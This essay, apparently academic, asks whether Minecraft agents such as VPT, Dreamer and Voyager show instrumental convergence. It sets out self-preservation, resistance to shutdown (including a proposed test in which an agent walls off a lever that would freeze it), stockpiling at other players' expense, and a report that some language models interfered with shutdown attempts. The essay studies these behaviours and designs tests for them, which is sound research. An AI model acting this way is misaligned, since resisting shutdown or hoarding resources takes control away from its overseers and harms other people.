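Another possible way to tell the sources of caution apart is to put the same agent in the same danger with different inventories. An agent rewarded for health has the same reason to hide each time, and one following a simple script will run away at the same number of hearts. An agent that stays alive in order to pursue another goal should be more careful when it has more to lose. Habits copied from human players are harder to rule out, because people also take fewer risks when carrying diamonds.

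Voyager's characters lose very little by dying, since they keep their belongings and reappear near where they died. If such a character puts great effort into avoiding a fall, the convergence argument does not explain this well. The language model may instead have learned that death is bad from text about ordinary games.

If a character is starving at the bottom of a pit with an empty inventory, dying may be the quickest way forward, because it would respawn fed and outside the pit. An agent that values survival only as a means to its goal should then let itself starve or look for something to jump off. A researcher who counts deaths as failures of self-preservation would penalize this agent for doing what its goal requires. An agent that avoided every death that set it back but sought out the few that saved time would give better evidence of means-end reasoning than one that never died.

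A health reward would not necessarily prevent this. Over a whole game, Dreamer's health rewards add up to 0.01 times the number of hearts the character has at the end minus the number it had at the start. If researchers let the character respawn after a death and kept the same reward rule, losing all ten hearts would subtract 0.10 and respawning with ten new ones would add 0.10 back.

Death in ordinary Minecraft is therefore a poor model of shutdown. The agent's pursuit of a diamond ends at the reset, when the experimenter's program stops the game, not when the agent dies. A VPT agent receives only past frames of the screen as input, and nothing it does with the mouse and keyboard inside the game can delay the reset. So its failure to resist the reset is not evidence that it would accept a shutdown it could prevent.

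### From monsters to people

This limits what Minecraft can show about the most worrying step in Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, where he extends his argument from obstacles in general to people who try to switch the AI off.

Besides skill at removing obstacles, that step requires the agent to understand that a person is about to stop it, have some way of preventing this, and care too little about the person's wishes to hold back. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough for the argument about human disempowerment. An agent might see far too little harm in disempowering people, or value its own goal so highly that the goal outweighs that harm. A slight error in its goals would not be enough, as in Thorstad's example of a system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea.

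In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down in experiments, while others complied.

Minecraft could provide a simple test of the same step. Suppose another player is walking towards a lever, and the agent has enough blocks to wall it off. In some games the lever freezes the agent for the rest of the game, in others it does nothing, and in a third set the agent has already delivered its diamond. The instructions tell the agent which case applies. An agent that preserves itself as a means to its goal should build the wall only when the lever works and the diamond is still missing. If it builds the wall every time, it may just be copying stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

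The reviewer who voted against Soares's essay agreed that one might expect an agent that removes obstacles to treat people the same way, but thought that a strong enough wish to act with integrity could hold it back. In the lever test, the experimenter could tell the agent that other players may stop it whenever they like. If the agent then left the lever alone but still fought off zombies to reach its diamond, it would be removing obstacles without treating people as obstacles.

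Thorstad relies on the same possibility. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that a model can recognise reasons against an extreme means even when its stated goal leaves them out. It is weaker evidence about how a model will act, because one that answers this question well may still behave differently after hours of work on a task, when the conflict is less obvious.

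The reviewer argues that an agent's wants need not carry over to new situations in dangerous ways. This is very plausible for VPT and Dreamer, whose responses to zombies come from many encounters with zombies and would hardly carry over to a person at a power switch. It is less reassuring for language models, whose training text describes power switches and what they do. The reviewer considers designing agents to prevent dangerous carryover sound in principle but has doubts about whether it is practical.

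The remaining option is to keep people in the loop and not build systems that pursue long tasks on their own, despite the economic pressure to build them. The agent that asked an expert for help when it could not find wood in the desert shows how this might look in Minecraft. It also suggests that people are not always obstacles, because the convergence argument gives the agent a reason to keep the expert available as long as the expert's advice makes success more likely. The agent would not have that reason if the expert told it to stop looking for wood.

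## Replacing lost tools and gathering resources

Instrumental convergence arguments also predict that agents will acquire resources, and a Minecraft agent spends most of its time acquiring them. Three kinds of acquisition are easy to confuse. An agent that loses its stone pickaxe and makes another is *regaining* a prerequisite. An agent that mines three pieces of iron ore for an iron pickaxe is *gathering* what its current target requires. An agent that keeps chopping trees when it already has more wood than its target could use is *stockpiling*.

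Any competent player replaces lost tools and gathers resources, because it can't get diamonds otherwise. Both behaviors fit the arguments for instrumental convergence, but they could also come from copied habits, reactive policies or scaffold rules. Stockpiling resources beyond what the task requires would be more distinctive evidence of convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes Bostrom's claim that even a superintelligence that only wanted to calculate the digits of π would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

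A few spares still count as gathering. Suppose that an agent has a chance $p$ of losing each pickaxe it uses on a trip, that replacing one down in the mine takes $d$ seconds, and that making a spare beforehand takes $c$ seconds. The $k$-th spare helps only if the agent loses $k$ pickaxes, so it is worth making if

$$p^k d > c.$$

If a tool has a 20 per cent chance of being lost and takes three minutes to replace, the first spare saves 36 seconds on average and the second saves about 7. Each spare takes 20 seconds to prepare, so a sensible agent working towards the target packs only one.

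### What each item pays

An agent that earns a reward for an item needs no further reason to collect it. The table lists the rewards for Dreamer and VPT.

| Item | Dreamer, first one only | VPT, each | Number that VPT's rewards cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1/8 | 8 |
| Planks | 1 | 1/20 | 20 |
| Stick | 1 | 1/16 | 16 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 1 | 1/11 | 11 |
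| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 0 | 2/5 | 5 |
| Torch | 0 | 1/8 | 16 |
| Iron ore | 1 | 4/3 | 3 |
| Iron ingot | 1 | 4/3 | 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1 | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 0 | 8 | No limit |

Dreamer needs three pieces of iron ore for an iron pickaxe but earns a point only for the first. Hafner and colleagues note that Dreamer has to learn to collect some items several times to reach the next milestone. Training can have reinforced collecting the second and third pieces only through the later rewards they led to, so Dreamer's gathering is at least a learned means to a later reward. VPT is rewarded for every piece, so that direct reward could explain its gathering.

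Baker and colleagues chose the quantities by working backwards from a diamond pickaxe and estimating what a human player might collect on the way. They also included torches for safety. VPT earns two points for having the torches and rarely places them, so carrying 16 into a cave is not evidence of prudence, as it might be for a person. VPT also earns a reward for every additional diamond, so hoarding diamonds would not be evidence of instrumental convergence either.

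The logs are more interesting. By the researchers' count, five are enough to craft everything on the list, but VPT earns a reward for up to eight, since a player who runs short can turn spare logs into fuel, sticks or another crafting table. In practice the agent rarely collects the extra ones. Discounting may explain why. A log takes about 60 steps to chop and pays 0.125, while every later reward arrives 60 steps later than it would have. If $V$ is the discounted value of those later rewards, the extra log is worth chopping only when

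$$0.999^{60}\,(0.125 + V) > V,$$

which holds if $V$ is below about 2. Planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe pay four points between them, and an agent with five logs can have them all soon, so $V$ is probably higher than that. The agent therefore had little incentive to build up even a small reserve, although its designers had put a price on one.

### What a replacement is worth

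Dreamer gets no reward for a second stone pickaxe. Baker and colleagues do not say whether VPT gets another reward for regaining a lost item. If so, the agent could gain four points each time it dropped its iron pickaxe and picked it up again. All the items up to the iron pickaxe are worth 24 points in total, and the final agent's reward levelled off at around 25, some of it from diamonds. This is consistent with rewarding each item only once, though the agent may also never have discovered that it could gain points by dropping items and picking them up again.

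If an agent gets no reward for replacing a tool, the replacement is valuable only for the later rewards it leads to. Suppose that the new pickaxe leads to a reward of 1 after 60 seconds. It is then worth about 0.03 with Dreamer's discount factor and about 0.30 with VPT's. These values are calculated from the published rewards and discount factors, and neither team reports them.

This can change what a well-trained agent does after a loss. Suppose an agent that has never made a furnace loses its stone pickaxe beside its crafting table and has two sticks and eight pieces of cobblestone. It could make a furnace at once, but that would use all the cobblestone, so it would have to start again from a wooden pickaxe and would take two minutes to reach iron ore. Or it could make a stone pickaxe first, dig up enough cobblestone for a furnace within ten seconds, and reach the ore after one minute.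 The table shows the combined reward for the furnace and the first piece of ore.

| Agent | Furnace first | Pickaxe first |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 | 0.55 + 0.03 = 0.58 |
| VPT | 1.00 + 0.12 = 1.12 | 0.82 + 0.40 = 1.22 |

After losing a pickaxe, VPT should replace it immediately, while Dreamer should make the furnace first and replace the pickaxe afterwards. Both agents would be doing what their training rewards, though an observer might conclude that Dreamer had not noticed the loss or cared less about iron than VPT did.

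### The many uses of a log

Wood looks like a good candidate for a convergent resource. One can draw the game's recipes as a graph, with an arrow from each item to everything that requires it, and count how many targets lie downstream of a given item. For an item $i$ and a set of targets $T$, the share that depends on it is

$$u_T(i) = \frac{\text{number of targets in } T \text{ that require } i}{\text{number of targets in } T}.$$

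Of the 15 items on VPT's reward list, 14 are not logs, and 13 of those require a log at some stage, assuming the player takes nothing from village chests. The exception is the stick, which sometimes drops from broken leaves. Cobblestone is required for seven other items on the list, iron ore for four and a diamond for one. An agent should therefore start by collecting logs, whether its goal is a torch or a diamond.

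The sample is biased because Baker and colleagues built the list from the requirements of a diamond pickaxe, so nearly everything on it belongs to the same chain. Their experiment with written instructions gives a different sample of activities: digging as far as possible, collecting dirt, exploring, making a house, collecting seeds, finding water and chopping wood. Excluding chopping wood itself, the share of targets that strictly depend on wood falls from 93 per cent to zero, since a player can build a house out of dirt. Neither sample is representative of a game with over 350 recipes and many activities that involve no recipe.

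The usefulness of wood is both a case of instrumental convergence and a result of how Mojang designed the game, because which means are useful always depends on the environment. The graph establishes the claim that Thorstad calls Goal Realization, but only for crafted targets in Minecraft. The designers could undo this by letting players make pickaxes from clay. They deliberately made players go through wood and stone to reach better tools. Nobody designed the real world that way, so the share of Minecraft items that need wood is weak evidence of how many real-world goals would benefit from money or electricity.

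The count also depends on how finely one divides the targets. Suppose someone adds a thousand decorative blocks to the game, all made from dirt. Dirt would then have more uses than wood, but an agent looking for a diamond would have no more reason to collect it than before. Thorstad makes a similar objection to Turner and colleagues' theorem about avoiding shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it.

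Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive options. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case developers can easily keep them harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but then counting states no longer shows that the agent would avoid an ordinary shutdown.

### Useful to have, costly to get

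An agent may have no good reason to gather a resource, even a useful one. Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the money. His simplest counterexample is a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would only delay it. Likewise, a Minecraft agent whose goal is to get one diamond quickly should walk past most of the trees it sees.

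One reply is that acquiring resources would have very small drawbacks for a superintelligence, so it would be more willing to acquire them. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so nobody can call the drawbacks small without assuming something about the agent's desires. In Minecraft, collecting one log takes about three seconds. That is a trivial drawback for an agent with a whole day to spare, but a large one for VPT because of how it discounts future rewards.

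Gallow also examines the question with decision theory. He imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown, and models this by giving each possible outcome an independent random value. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. When there are more options, or several decisions in a row, Gallow finds that Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance and actions that allow more choices later. In many decisions, Sia also leans towards keeping its present desires. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

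A reserve of tools might seem to leave less to chance, but this tendency does not favor reserves as such. If the random values follow a normal distribution, Sia's probability of choosing an action rises with

$$\lVert P \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{w} P(w)^2},$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability that the action leads to outcome $w$. Suppose that a mining trip ends with a diamond 90 per cent of the time if the agent packs a spare pickaxe, and 50 per cent of the time if it does not. The two values are 0.91 and 0.71, so packing the spare is the more likely choice. But throwing away every pickaxe, which might leave a 10 per cent chance of a diamond, also scores 0.91. What raises the score is a predictable result, and a predictable failure counts as much as a predictable success.

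The tendency to favor actions that leave more choices later comes closer to a prediction about resources. A character with wood can craft more things than one without, but an agent in a forest loses no options by leaving the trees alone, since it can chop them whenever it needs to. Collecting wood matters more at the mouth of a deep mine or the edge of a desert, where going on without it rules out many options for a while. An agent that doesn't know what it will have to do next should therefore collect wood there, even if its present task requires none. An agent that habitually chops the nearest tree would show the opposite pattern, collecting more wood in the forest than at the mine or desert.

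Turner and colleagues also conjecture that if the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad objects that they offer little argument for this. Their theorems concern keeping options open, and an agent could do that without taking anything from anyone. Taking too much can even reduce an agent's options because other agents create choices, as Gallow points out in the case of eliminating humans. For example, a Minecraft agent that kills villagers for their belongings can no longer trade with them.

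Dreamer and VPT are poor tests of the conjecture because their incentives don't reach far ahead. A common measure of this reach for a discounted agent is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives 333 steps (17 seconds of play) for Dreamer and 1,000 steps (50 seconds) for VPT. If neither agent hoards, that may be because a hoard would bring reward too late to matter.

These disagreements depend partly on what it means to help with a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Some accounts use probability. In a simple version, a sixth log promotes getting a diamond if it raises the chance of getting one by any amount. By that standard almost any stockpile would promote the goal, though few would be worth the time.

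### When the prompt asks for progress

Language-model agents can choose their own tasks, so their choices might show what they gather without being told to. Voyager is the obvious candidate to study. Its scaffold prompts the model for each new task, giving it the character's inventory and surroundings and lists of completed and failed tasks. The model often proposes collecting materials or making better tools.

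The prompt sets the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, and it tells the model to look for rare resources and upgrade its equipment. A model that proposes an iron pickaxe is therefore following instructions. The prompt also discourages stockpiling by allowing the model to repeat a task only when it needs more materials.

The Voyager paper gives the example of an agent in a desert that learns to harvest sand and cactus before iron. This order fits an instruction to find new things better than a search for widely useful resources, since cactus has few uses in crafting. A more revealing experiment would replace that instruction with one like "plant as many flowers as you can" and leave out any mention of equipment. If the agent still sought iron tools, researchers could ask whether the tools helped with the flowers or whether the model had learned from its training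 text that good players get iron.

### Hoarding for the wrong reason

An agent can also stockpile things that do not help it reach its target. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys, which came to value the keys themselves. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept chopping as fast as it could in new environments and destroyed the forest. An agent gathering wood for some further goal would have left enough trees to supply it later.

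Thorstad doubts that language models would make this kind of mistake. When he suggested collecting only keys, GPT-4o answered that hoarding them would be counterproductive because the game rewards opening chests. But a model that can explain the mistake might still make it when acting. In a 2026 grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a key when there was no door to open. This comes close to a test of unneeded acquisition, although it involved a single key rather than a stockpile.

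### A test for stockpiling

A better experiment would give the same language-model agent a different target in each game, such as a diamond, ten seeds, a dirt house or a hill a thousand blocks away. The instructions would name only the target, and the agent would earn nothing for resources. When it finished, a program would compare its stock $x_i$ of each item with $n_i$, the most that any sensible route from the start would have left over, including worthwhile spares:

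$$E_i = \max(0,\ x_i - n_i).$$

The excess $E_i$ is the stockpile. Researchers could then vary what the agent has reason to expect and tell it which version of the game it is in.

| What the agent expects | Stockpiling as a means | Copied habit of collecting wood |
|---|---|---|
| The game ends when it reaches the target | Little or no excess | Excess wood |
| A second, unknown target will follow | Some excess of widely useful items | Excess wood |
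| A second target will follow, but all trees will disappear first | A larger excess of wood | About the same as before |
| A second target will follow, and the recipes use clay instead of wood | Excess clay | Excess wood |

The clay row best separates a resource's usefulness from human custom, because few players have ever had a reason to hoard clay. If the agent switched to clay regardless of its first target, and stopped collecting it when no second target would follow, that would be good evidence that it gathers resources as a means to an end. To count as convergence as well, the result would have to hold for agents with a wide range of targets, including ones unrelated to crafting, such as the distant hill.

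Evidence of this kind would support what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue the same means, but it would not show that they would do so at other people's expense. Researchers could test for this by adding a second player who needs wood from the same few trees. An agent that took enough for its likely needs and left the rest would be stockpiling as many people do. If it filled chest after chest while the other player had nothing to build with, its behavior would look much more like the accumulation that Turner and colleagues conjecture.
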